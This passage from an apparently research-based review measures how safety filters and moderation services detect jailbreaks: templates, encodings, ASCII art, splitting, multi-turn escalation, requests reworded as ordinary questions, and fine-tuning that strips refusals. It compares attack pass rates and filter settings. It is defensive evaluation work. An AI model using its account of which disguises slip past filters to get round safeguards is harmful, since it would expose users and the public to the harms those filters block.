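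A request's disguise can also trigger a model's trained refusals. Chu and colleagues put 160 forbidden questions to Llama 3.1, which answered 39% of them when asked plainly and none when they were placed inside three templates popular on the internet. The rate for plain questions was high because many of them were on mild subjects, such as political campaigning.

Of the other disguises, nested fiction lowered the detection rate of OpenAI's service by 4 percentage points compared with direct requests, splitting lowered it by 20, and the code-based attack lowered it by 76. The code-based attack also lowered Llama Guard's detection rate the most, but Llama Guard still flagged 39% of the prompts.

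All six filters flagged the escalating conversations at within three percentage points of their rates for direct requests, although the filters otherwise behave very differently. Xin and colleagues conclude that the finished conversation remains recognisably harmful. This result needs some care, because the close match suggests that the text given to the filters still contained the goal in nearly plain words.

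### Harmless requests under the same filters

On the harmless counterparts, OpenAI's service had a false positive rate of 5% and Llama Guard 6%. These requests are hard to classify because they share topics with the harmful ones. One false positive, for example, was a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. Most of the errors concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. Both rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, most of which is unrelated to these topics.

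Two other filters had lower pass rates. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that Xin and colleagues asked to act as a filter, passed at most 6% of any attack on the two OpenAI models, but it also flagged 14% of the harmless requests and took about seven seconds per case, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard. Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier, passed almost nothing because it flagged nearly everything, including all 417 harmless requests. The o3 results also support Xin and colleagues' main finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, which would be trivial if it rested on Prompt Guard alone.

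Other teams find that Prompt Guard raises far fewer false alarms. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, measured a false positive rate of 0.6%. Prompt Guard labels jailbreaks and injected instructions separately, and the teams may have counted different labels as alarms.

In the tests by Mariaccia and colleagues, some specialised filters missed nearly all direct requests. Prompt Guard flagged about 55% of disguised requests but only 5% of direct ones. LLM Guard, another open filter, flagged about 80% of disguised requests and less than 1% of direct ones. (The paper's summary table swaps the two columns, as its results by category of harm show.) These programs had learned to recognise the form of known jailbreaks, so an attacker could get past them with a direct request and would then face only the model's own training.

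The harmless requests in Xin and colleagues' test were all in plain words, so the false positive rates don't measure how the filters treat disguised harmless requests. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested this in *BELLS-O* on 19 of the 33 filters they compared. They applied the same 13 disguises to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests from their test of direct requests, then added three collections from other sources. Harmless requests still counted as harmless when disguised.

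On direct requests, the best filter caught 94.9% of harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Both kinds of error were more common on disguised requests. Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model acting as a filter, caught 92.9% of direct harmful requests and flagged 1.7% of direct harmless ones. For disguised requests, the rates averaged over the four collections were 74.4% and 29.3%. This lowered d′, the signal detection measure of how well a filter separates the two groups, from about 3.6 to 1.2. Disguise moved the harmful and harmless groups toward each other, whereas in the worked model only the harmful group moved.

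Specialised jailbreak detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4% on disguised harmless requests, against 14.2% for general-purpose models. The most sensitive detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of disguised harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of disguised harmless ones, so it was mostly detecting disguise rather than harm.

Newer general-purpose models did not consistently catch more harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77.7% of disguised harmful requests, about the same as Sonnet 4.5, but the false positive rate fell from 25.6% to 14.4%. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore better at separating harmful from harmless requests, with d′ rising from about 1.4 to 1.8. GPT-5.4 was only less strict than GPT-5.2. It had fewer false positives (12.5% against 15.9%) but also caught fewer harmful requests (86.4% against 90.5%), and its d′ was no higher.

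### Readable and encoded requests

Encoding produced the largest gap between the input and output filters. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, OpenAI's service flagged 5% of the code-based attack's prompts and 24% of the answers, and the pass rate was 76%. The same pattern held on all seven models, with 1–10% of prompts flagged and pass rates of 41–81%. On each model, the pass rate equals the share of answers left unflagged, to the nearest percentage point, so the input filter caught almost nothing that the output filter would have missed.

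Llama Guard did better against the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B. It flagged 56% of prompts and 61% of answers. Only 20% of cases passed both checks, so the two must have caught partly different cases. The o3 filter flagged 97–99% of the prompts. GradSafe, which looks for characteristic patterns in a model's gradients, caught 97% of direct requests but none of the encoded ones.

A filter that catches encoded requests may miss other disguises. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Llama Guard 4 caught every request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but only 49% of requests in one well-known role-play template. Prompt Guard caught every request in the template but none in Base64, and OpenAI's service also caught none in Base64.

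The perfect score for Llama Guard 4 is hard to interpret because the harmless requests in that test were not encoded. A filter that blocked all encoded text would have scored just as well. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which examines how models rather than filters respond to encoded prompts, proposes a better design. Each harmful request has a harmless partner, and both appear as plain text, as encoded text inside a template, and as plain text inside the same template. The third version separates the effect of the template from that of the encoding.

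Decoding requests before filtering them can be a simple fix for standard encodings. The input filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught 7% of harmful requests in Base64, and 100% once a preliminary step had decoded them. The filter's threshold stayed the same, and the average score rose from 0.09 to 0.63. But decoding works only for encodings the developer has anticipated. Waibl and colleagues found that ASCII art, which draws letters out of other characters, had the lowest median detection rate of their 13 disguises, 11.6%. Of the 19 filters they tested on it, 17 caught less than half, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

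Encoding a request helps an attacker only if the model can decode it. Chu and colleagues found that requests encoded in Base64 succeeded 2% of the time against ChatGLM3, a small model, and 49% of the time against the much more capable GPT-4. An encoded prompt that passes a filter may therefore fail on a weak model but still get a full answer from a strong one.

### From an unflagged request to a harmful answer

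A case can pass the filters without producing a harmful answer. For the code-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B, 76% of cases passed OpenAI's service, but only 38% had produced a harmful answer. Xin and colleagues don't tabulate the overlap, but their figures set limits on it. If a share s of cases succeeds against the bare model and a share p passes the filters, the share that does both is at least s + p − 1 and at most the smaller of s and p.

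The success rate against the filtered model was therefore between 14% and 38% with OpenAI's service. With Llama Guard, which passed 20%, it was between 0% and 20%.

The limits on an attack's success rate against a filtered model can be much tighter when the model has weak safety training. Rephrasing by a second model succeeded 98% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B without a filter, and 28% of cases passed OpenAI's service, so between 26% and 28% must have succeeded against the filtered model. The prompts were readable, and the service flagged 71% of them. For the code-based attack on the same model, 56% passed, but the success rate against the filtered model could be anywhere from 0% to 44%. A high pass rate alone doesn't show that an encoded attack is more dangerous than a readable one.

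Some of the published figures can't be right. For one rewriting attack on GPT-4-Turbo, the table lists Llama Guard as flagging 92% of prompts but passing 21% of cases, when at most 8% could have passed. The figures quoted here don't have this problem, but small differences between neighbouring results deserve little weight.

The models are also old. The newest dates from November 2024, and Llama Guard has had several successors. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Newer models can decode more disguises, which helps the attacker, but many also have better safety training, and a newer filter may decode the disguise as well as the model does.

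### Input and output filters by class of disguise

Refusals also distort any comparison between Xin and colleagues' input and output rates. On GPT-4-Turbo, for example, OpenAI's service flagged only 8% of the answers to nested fiction, but the attack had succeeded only 6% of the time.

*SoK*, the guardrail survey by Wang and colleagues, offers a better comparison. They ran the same filter before or after the same model, Llama-3-8B, and measured how often the guarded system gave a harmful answer. WildGuard is an open moderation model, and GuardReasoner is a filter that writes out its reasoning before deciding.

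| Class of attack | No filter | WildGuard: input | WildGuard: output | GuardReasoner: input | GuardReasoner: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates collected online | 7.8% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Automatically varied templates | 49% | 0% | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Rephrasing by a second model | 13% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Splitting | 10% | 8% | 6% | 8% | 3% |
| Translation into Bengali | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
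| Multi-turn conversation | 22.7% | 15.0% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 10.7% |

Input filters did better against templates and rephrasing, and output filters did better against splitting, translation and long conversations. A template adds conspicuous text to the request, which an input filter can detect but which doesn't appear in the answer. Splitting or translation makes the request hard to recognise, but the answer may still be plain. Some of these differences amount to only a few cases, since three of the six attacks used just 100 goals each, but both filters show the same pattern in every row.

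Llama-3-8B refused most of these attacks by itself, so the attack success rates understate how much the input filters missed. WildGuard's input version let through 50% of the split requests and 80% of the Bengali ones, compared with 3% of the templates. More of the missed attacks would have succeeded against a model that was more willing to answer.

In the survey, Llama Guard's position made almost no difference to the attack success rate, which was 22.7% with the filter at the input and 22.5% with it at the output. Both were hardly below the 23.7% of the unfiltered model. The survey's pass rates are a misleading guide to where to put a filter. Llama Guard's average pass rate was 70% at the input and 23% at the output, but the input figure counts every unflagged request, while the output figure counts only the harmful answers that the filter missed.

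The studies disagree most about multi-turn attacks. Xin and colleagues found escalation easy to detect, but in the survey, WildGuard's input version let through 76% of the multi-turn attacks and Llama Guard's let through 97%. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a newer test of the same multi-turn attack, three filters let through 98.5–99.8% of the sessions, and Llama Guard reduced the success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%. The disagreement makes sense if, as suggested above, Xin and colleagues' filters received text that stated the goal almost openly.

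### Requests that look like ordinary questions

Encodings and templates look unusual, but a filter has less evidence when the disguised request reads like something an honest person might ask. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, tested this with 100 harmful requests and 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their filter was a second copy of the model being tested, which scored each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and blocked anything below 2.

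At that threshold the filter passed 1.5% of the harmful requests in their direct form. It also passed 93% of a set of harmless requests that merely sound harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. These are the averages over the 11 models for seven disguises:

| Form of request | Success without filter | Pass rate | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template telling the model to ignore its rules | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
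| Code-based attack | 61.3% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Nested fiction | 52.4% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Cipher | 49.4% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Pretext of writing a novel | 54.1% | 49.6% | 34.6% |
| Pretext of training security staff | 16.1% | 52.6% | 9.5% |
| Rewording as an ordinary question | 56.6% | 75.1% | 42.8% |

Without the filter, the code-based attack was slightly more successful than the rewording, but with the filter, the rewording succeeded about 25 times as often as the code-based attack. The rewording's pass rate was also about 50 times that of the original direct requests.

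The models behind these averages differed widely. As filters, GPT-5 and o3 each passed only 1% of the requests that used a novel as a pretext, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 passed all of them. GPT-5 and o3 were much worse at catching the rewording. GPT-5 passed 73% of the reworded requests, and the attack succeeded 31% of the time. With o3, 86% passed and the attack succeeded 54% of the time.

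Xu and colleagues also asked the models to rate how closely each kind of request resembled normal ones, and the attacks with higher ratings generally had higher pass rates. They describe this only as an association, since the attacks differ in many other ways. The success rates may also overstate how well the attacks work. The judge counted an answer as unsafe if somebody could plausibly misuse it, and a general answer to an ordinary-sounding question can meet that standard without being much use to a criminal.

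*JailbreakRadar* supports the main result with other models and defences. When Chu and colleagues combined eight defences, including OpenAI's moderation service and three versions of Llama Guard, the success rate of every template-based attack fell to zero, even for one that had averaged 87% without them. Base64 requests succeeded 2% of the time. Two methods that use a second model to rephrase the request still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time, and a splitting attack succeeded 36% of the time.

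A stricter filter might stop more of the ordinary-looking requests, but none of these tests shows how many honest questions it would also block. Xu and colleagues measured false positives on harmless questions with alarming words in them, but not on the honest questions a stricter filter would be most likely to block, which are those framed like the attacks.

People also disagree about what a filter should do with such questions. Xu and colleagues showed 95 people seven requests that could come from either an honest or a malicious user. When someone who feared being a victim asked about common manipulation tactics, 49.5% of participants favoured answering, 12.6% favoured refusing, and the rest were unsure. 66.3% favoured refusing a question about how somebody had made a bomb in a school laboratory. The false positive rate therefore depends partly on whose judgments are used as the correct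 answers.

### What fixed attacks cannot show

Most of these attacks date from when researchers tested jailbreaks on models without a separate filter, so their designers had little reason to avoid looking suspicious to one. This partly explains the template attack's pass rate of zero. The filters can stop that template, but someone who sees it fail will try something else. Waibl and colleagues wanted to test jailbreaks that don't depend on a particular model, so they left out prompts that a program optimises against one. They also didn't test any filter with prompts tailored to its weaknesses.

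Averages over a list of attacks have a similar problem, because an attacker doesn't choose from the list at random. The six disguises tested on GPT-4-Turbo had an average pass rate of about 30% with OpenAI's service, but an attacker who knew which one worked best would have had a rate of 47%. Someone who tried all six on each goal would have done at least as well and perhaps much better. We can't calculate how much better, because the published rates don't show how many goals pass in at least one form. Xin and colleagues say their budget for queries to commercial models ruled out large numbers of attempts.

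The defender doesn't adapt in these tests either. Xu and colleagues built an attack that resembles ordinary requests, and its two versions passed the general filter 87% and 96% of the time on average. When they then described the attack to two of the models that served as filters, the pass rates on the same requests dropped to between 8% and 25%. They didn't measure how many harmless requests the informed filter blocked, or test whether a small change to the attack would have restored its success.

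Wang and colleagues included three attacks that revise their prompts in response to replies, though not necessarily to the filter's verdicts. Two of them, automatically varied templates and rephrasing by a second model, still failed almost completely against the best filters. The third, in which several cooperating models plan and rewrite a conversation, succeeded 91% of the time against the model without a filter and 85–97% under 12 of the 13 filter configurations. The remaining configuration reduced its success rate to 64% and had the highest false positive rate on everyday requests, 8.3%.

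## Tests that change the filter's setting or position

The laboratory tests in the last section changed the requests and left each filter at one setting. A business that builds a chatbot on Microsoft Azure, Google's Gemini or Amazon Bedrock can choose how readily the provider's filter blocks each kind of content, and sometimes whether it runs at all, but the chatbot's users see only the replies.

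### What "low" and "high" mean

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a filter that covers four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter grades the severity of text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Customers set a threshold of low, medium or high, separately for prompts and answers, and the filter blocks text graded at or above it. A high threshold is therefore the most lenient setting. The default is medium, which lets text graded low through. Any customer can switch between the three thresholds, but turning the filter off requires Microsoft's approval.

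Amazon Bedrock uses the same words the other way round. According to *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, the customer sets a "filter strength". At high strength, the filter blocks even text it classifies as harmful with low confidence. At low strength, it blocks only text it classifies as harmful with high confidence.

Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for Gemini API developers, has clearer labels: "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most". Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes similar settings for business customers.

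| Service | What the levels grade | Most lenient setting that still blocks | Strictest setting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Severity | High threshold | Low threshold | Medium |
| Gemini API | Probability of being unsafe | Block few | Block most | Off since Gemini 2.5 |
| Google Cloud | Probability, with or without severity | Block few | Block most | Off since Gemini 2.5 |
| Bedrock | Confidence that text is harmful | Low strength | High strength | No filter until the customer creates one |

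A "high" threshold can mean a lenient filter, while a "high" filter strength means a strict one. Microsoft gets this wrong in its own documentation. In its description of severity levels, it calls the low threshold, which flags the most, the "least restrictive setting", and the high threshold the "most restrictive". In its guide to configuring guardrails, it advises customers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds", which would make the filter more lenient.

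Severity and probability also differ. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse harm. A probability setting works like the threshold in the theory section's worked model. A severity setting also changes what counts as harmful, so making it stricter partly changes the policy. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity text is a message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. If the filter grades that message as intended, the default setting lets it through and the strictest setting blocks it.

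### What the settings leave unchanged

Azure uses a separate detector for jailbreaks, which its four filter levels don't affect. The detector is on by default and gives a yes-or-no result, so customers can't make it stricter. Bedrock and the Gemini API do offer levels for jailbreak detection. Microsoft's descriptions of Azure's four harm categories also don't mention fraud or hacking, so a lower severity threshold may do little against requests for either.

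Some requests go unchecked at any filter setting. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says that, for two of the ways to call a model, the prompt-attack filter checks nothing unless the developer tags the user's text. Azure by default checks only the latest user message for the four kinds of harm, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. This makes the filter weaker against attacks that escalate gradually over several messages. If the Azure filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

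The settings also don't determine how much an attacker can learn about the filter. Azure can return the severity grade for each category to the developer, and Google Cloud can return numerical scores. A chatbot's users normally see neither, but an attacker who opens a developer account could see them for the same kind of filter, which would give grey-box access. Google Cloud says it doesn't update the adjustable filter for model versions already released. A customer whose filter misses a newly disguised request has to choose a stricter setting, add another filter or move to a newer model.

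### Three platforms at their strictest setting

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compares the filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including some for AI systems, and the article promotes them. The researchers turned on every safety filter at its strictest level and used the same language model on all three platforms. They finished testing before 10 March 2025.

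The test set contained 1,000 harmless prompts, mostly everyday questions, mathematics and code review requests. It also contained 123 prompts from a public jailbreak collection, all of which had already worked on at least one model.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked at the input (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreak prompts blocked at the input (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
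| Jailbreak prompts missed at the input | 58 | 11 | 9 |
| Harmful answers caught by the output filter alone (of 14) | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful answers missed by the output filter alone | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The number of misses for Platform 1 is uncertain, because Unit 42 gives 51 in its breakdown by prompt type. On every platform, most of the missed prompts used role play.

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreak prompts than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless ones. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. Platform 3 was the strictest of the three but the worst at telling jailbreaks from harmless prompts, as measured by d′ from signal detection theory. Its d′ was about 2.6, compared with about 3.9 for Platform 2 and 3.2 for Platform 1, though Platform 1's figure is rough because it depends on a single blocked prompt.

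The researchers switched off the input filters to test the output filters alone. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts, which left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch. With the input filters on, the output filters blocked only two answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. The model still refused most of the prompts that reached it.

Unit 42 tested only one setting per platform, so the comparison can't show what happens when a customer makes a filter stricter. It does show that the strictest settings differ greatly between platforms. The harmless prompts were mostly far from any dangerous topic, so a filter that passed them might still block a nurse's question about overdoses.

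### Before the model, after it, or on both sides

A customer can also choose where to filter. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the options using Azure's filter at its medium threshold. Half of the team work at Microsoft, which sells the filter. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about hate, sex, violence and self-harm. People then graded the prompts and the answers from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, and rated 618 prompts but only 46 answers as harmful, meaning medium or high in severity.

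An answer counted as useful if it reached the user, was harmless and was relevant to the prompt. The last row of the table describes a system that rewrites flagged answers instead of blocking them. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Position of the filter | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown | Harmless prompts that ended in a block (of 632) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 46 | 0 |
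| Before the model | 47.8% | 16 | 41 |
| After the model | 85.7% | 30 | 26 |
| Both | 45.8% | 12 | 65 |
| After the model, with rewriting | 95.0% | 30 | 0 |

Filtering on both sides let through the fewest harmful answers, and filtering after the model preserved many more useful answers. But the difference in usefulness is smaller for a provider willing to block harmful prompts, because at most 41 of the 577 useful answers that the input filter removed were answers to harmless prompts. The rest were the model's safe responses to harmful prompts. For example, the model responded to a claim that Hindus are unintelligent with a detailed correction, which counts as useful, while a filter's stock message does not.

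The input filter also stopped more of the 46 harmful answers than the output filter did, 30 compared with 16. It did so by blocking 94% of the harmful prompts, though the model would have handled nearly all of them safely. There were nine harmful answers to harmless prompts, which the input filter can't reliably stop. In one case, a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, an old torture device, led the model to describe in detail how it crushes fingers.

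The output filter classified answers poorly. Of the 120 answers it blocked, people had graded 104 as harmless, and it missed 30 of the 46 harmful ones. Hu and colleagues note that the filter is better suited to short text that resembles a prompt. The answers averaged about 200 words and the prompts about 19, so a filter designed for answers might do better.

A second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, along with a different filter and answers from GPT-5. Language models did the grading. The order was the same as in the first test, with 92.6% useful answers when the filter came after the model, 84.3% when it came before and 83.2% with both. The number of harmful answers shown fell from 75 without a filter to 35 with the filter after the model, 16 with it before and 11 with both.

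The effects were much smaller in ordinary traffic. The team replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of production use. Removing the input filter while keeping the output filter cut the number of harmless prompts blocked from about 178 to 140 and raised the number of harmful answers shown from about 118 to 120. Privacy rules barred people from reading the conversations, so these figures rely on automatic grading that nobody has checked.

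These results favour output filtering mainly because the models refused or safely handled most harmful prompts without a filter's help. A successful jailbreak removes that protection. The study didn't test disguised requests separately, so it gives little reason to drop the input filter where determined attackers are the main concern. An output filter can also act too late to stop an AI agent from sending an email or deleting a file.

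### Rewriting flagged answers

In the rewriting system, a small language model replaced each flagged answer with a safer answer or a refusal that addressed the prompt. The filter then checked the new text once and blocked it if it failed. Of the 120 rewritten answers, 117 passed this check, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Choosing how to respond and writing the new text took 0.47 seconds on average, not counting the filter's checks.

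Rewriting therefore makes a strict output filter less disruptive for honest users. The same 30 harmful answers still reached users, because rewriting only changes answers that the filter flags. Some rewritten answers about self-harm also left out the crisis helplines that the originals had included.

An attacker may learn less from a rewritten answer than from a stock block message, because the filter's intervention is less obvious. Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

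### Moving the threshold

In the placement study, the team also repeated the first test at Azure's other two threshold settings. The last two columns below apply to the output filter and are again calculated from the published rates.

| Azure threshold | Prompts blocked by the input filter | Answers blocked by the output filter | Answers people graded at or above the threshold | Of those, blocked |
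|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (most lenient) | 25.3% | 1.8% | 7 | 0 |
| Medium | 49.8% | 9.6% | 46 | 16 |
| Low (strictest) | 66.2% | 41.0% | 141 | 95 |

At the high threshold, the output filter blocked more than 20 answers but none of the seven that people had graded high. At the low threshold, it blocked over 500, more than 400 of which people had graded completely safe. Lowering the threshold from medium to low quadrupled the number of blocked answers, and most of the additional blocks were mistakes.

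The usual error rate, the share of harmless prompts blocked, leaves out most of the extra prompts that the input filter blocked at the low setting. Hu and colleagues changed the definition of harm along with the threshold, so at the low setting a prompt counted as harmless only if people had graded it safe. The filter blocked about 200 more prompts at this setting than at medium, but most of them had a grade of low or above, so blocking them counted as correct. The error rate was 6.5% at medium and about 7% at low.

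Because the definition changes, readers also can't tell from the published rates whether the strictest output filter caught any of the 30 harmful answers missed at medium. The 46 answers it missed could include all, some or none of those 30.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well filters adapt when the definition of harm changes. They built a set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers with five grades of severity, and applied three rules for which grades counted as safe. The strict rule allowed only benign text, and the loose rule also allowed text of low or moderate severity. For the open filters, they chose a new threshold for each rule using a separate set of examples.

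Even so, accuracy varied considerably. The team measured it with F1, which combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On prompts, the open filter Qwen3Guard's F1 dropped by 19.2% from the strict rule to the loose one. GPT-5 followed written instructions for each rule instead of using a threshold, and its F1 still varied by more than 8%.

Part of this drop comes from the test, because half of the items are harmful under the strict rule but only a quarter are under the loose one, and F1 falls when harmful items become rarer. A filter that always caught 90% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.90 under the strict rule and 0.82 under the loose one. The rest of Qwen3Guard's drop suggests that its scores are a poor guide to severity. Like most filters, it learned to separate safe from unsafe text under one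 definition, and a text can clearly breach a policy without being very dangerous.

Ding and colleagues therefore trained a filter to score severity from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three rules. They report that it is more accurate and more consistent across the rules than existing filters. Their test set includes jailbreaks, but the results for each rule combine jailbreaks with other harmful requests.

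*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) proposes more broadly that any attempt to let less harm through must make a system less useful or harder to use. The team works for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters compared in the paper. The claim follows from the threshold model for a single filter with a movable threshold, but it need not hold between different filters. In Unit 42's test, Platform 2 caught 47 more jailbreak prompts than Platform 1 and blocked five more harmless ones.

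None of these studies sends harmless, direct and disguised requests through one filter at several settings and reports the results for each group separately. A customer considering a move from medium to low on Azure's filter can use the placement study to estimate how many more answers the filter would block, but not how many more jailbreaks it would stop. Xin and colleagues conclude that developers already tend to tune filters to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. If so, a stricter setting may add little protection against direct requests, as in the lower half of the worked threshold model, and its value would depend mostly on how many more disguised requests it stops.

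## Filters on training data in fine-tuning services

Some providers let customers retrain a model as well as choose its filter settings. In fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. The provider hosts the copy, and the customer sends it requests through an API. *Surgery* (2026) points out that this arrangement makes the provider wholly responsible for safety. The customer never sees the weights, so access remains black-box, but the customer's examples change those weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the method for tasks such as classification and nuanced translation. It sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50.

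Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals. Stanford HAI (2024) described a training run on OpenAI's service that cost $0.20 and made a model more willing to answer many kinds of harmful request. These included kinds the training data hadn't covered, so the researchers inferred that training had removed the safeguards rather than taught the model new behaviour. In another test, they got a similar result with 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools didn't flag. Without the refusals, the provider depends on its filters, which can screen the examples before training and the model's requests and answers afterwards.

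### The "high-restriction black-box" attacker

Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, object that earlier studies often gave attackers more access than a commercial service would, or left out defences that a provider would probably have. Their "high-restriction black-box" threat model imposes these limits:

- The attacker controls only the training examples.
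- The attacker can't see the model's architecture, its parameters or the training algorithm, and can't observe the model during training.
- The attacker may know that the provider filters data, but not which filter, protective training method or safety test it uses.
- The attacker receives the finished model only if it passes that test.

The attacker also wants the model to keep its general abilities. "High-restriction" describes the attacker's position, not how strict the filter is. The data filters that Li and colleagues tried let through 1.2–2.4% of openly harmful examples and 79–93% of disguised ones.

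Real services can help an attacker more than this threat model assumes. OpenAI tells customers which safety categories a rejected model failed, and Microsoft does the same without charging for the failed job. But the threat model also favors the attacker in one respect. It ends when the provider releases the model, so it leaves out any filter on later requests and answers, which might still block what the training data filter missed.

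### Harm that no single example contains

In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues call a defence "pointwise" if it judges each training example, or each later exchange, by itself. They argue that better classifiers can't remove a limit of pointwise defences, which is that every example in a dataset may comply with the provider's policy and look like an ordinary exchange while the dataset as a whole teaches the model something harmful. A filter can't block such examples without also blocking the same examples from honest customers.

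Davies and colleagues call this a diffuse threat, in which individually acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable outcome. They expect such threats to favour the attacker, since detecting them takes expensive auditing and tends to raise false alarms. Their argument doesn't rule out defences that compare many examples, which they leave to future work.

Comparing the average scores of whole datasets could reveal harmful data that a filter on single examples would miss. Suppose that the examples in a harmful dataset score, on average, only 0.1 standard deviations higher than harmless ones (d′ = 0.1). A filter that scores one example at a time is then almost useless, but for the average of 1,000 independent examples, d′ rises to 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. This estimate is optimistic because harmless datasets also differ from one another. For example, a toxicology company's examples might all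 score a little high. Averaging also doesn't help if the harmful examples score no higher than harmless ones.

A provider that judges examples one at a time must also decide how many flagged examples to allow in a dataset. If one flag is enough for rejection, a filter that wrongly flags each harmless example with an independent probability of 0.1% will reject 63% of harmless datasets with 1,000 examples. Davies and colleagues quote an OpenAI rule that rejects datasets with "too many" violations, but Li and colleagues found that one flagged example was enough for rejection.

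Fine-tuning on a dataset with no harmful pattern can still weaken a model's refusals. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a filter for such datasets that estimates how much each example would push the model towards complying with requests and removes the examples that would push it most. The filter still judges examples one at a time, but by their effect on the model, which may not be clear from their wording.

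### Screening datasets and protecting the training itself

The evidence is discouraging for screening a dataset by looking for examples that differ from the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 5,040 harmless mathematics examples and 100 planted ones. Most configurations found none of the planted examples. These were meant to extract proprietary data, so the result may not carry over exactly to examples meant to remove refusals. But anomaly detectors look for unusual text of any kind, and the planted examples apparently weren't very unusual.

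Another approach is to change the training so that harmful examples do less damage, so the provider doesn't have to find them. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports an average harmful score of 6.1 for its method on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 69.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the customer's task fell by less than one percentage point. The harmful score hardly changed as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 30%, while the score for Lisa, an older defence, rose from 26 to 45. *SLDR* (2026) instead repairs selected layers of the model after training, using harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

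An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, note that existing defences have done well when harmful content is mixed openly into the data. Guard models detected far less of it when it was inside otherwise harmless examples. Their own defence works on individual tokens during training, so it doesn't have to accept or reject whole examples.

### Testing the finished model

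Microsoft and OpenAI both test a customer's model before the customer can use it. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company first checks the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and withholds the model if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change these thresholds, and loosening the content filter described in the last section doesn't affect them.

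OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any category. Neither company's guide gives error rates. On OpenAI's developer forum, a customer in the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* complained that a dataset that had once passed now failed with the same settings, and someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another customer reported that OpenAI's public moderation service flagged hardly any of a training file that the fine-tuning service refused. These are anecdotes, but if the two filters differ, an attacker can't rely on the public one to test whether a training file will be accepted.

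A test of the model's answers can easily miss light contamination. In *CANARY* (2026), such a test first detected harmful medical advice in the training data when it made up 7.5% of the examples. At that level, four of the 30 answers to test prompts (13.3%) were harmful. *CANARY* also checks the model's internal activations (hidden states) for signs of contamination. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text produced no signal there. This is an encouraging sign that the check avoids false positives, although real customers' datasets are much more varied.

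More test prompts won't help if the model misbehaves only under conditions that the attacker knows and the tester doesn't. The tester needs some idea of what to look for, and the training data is the obvious place to get it.

### Auditing agents

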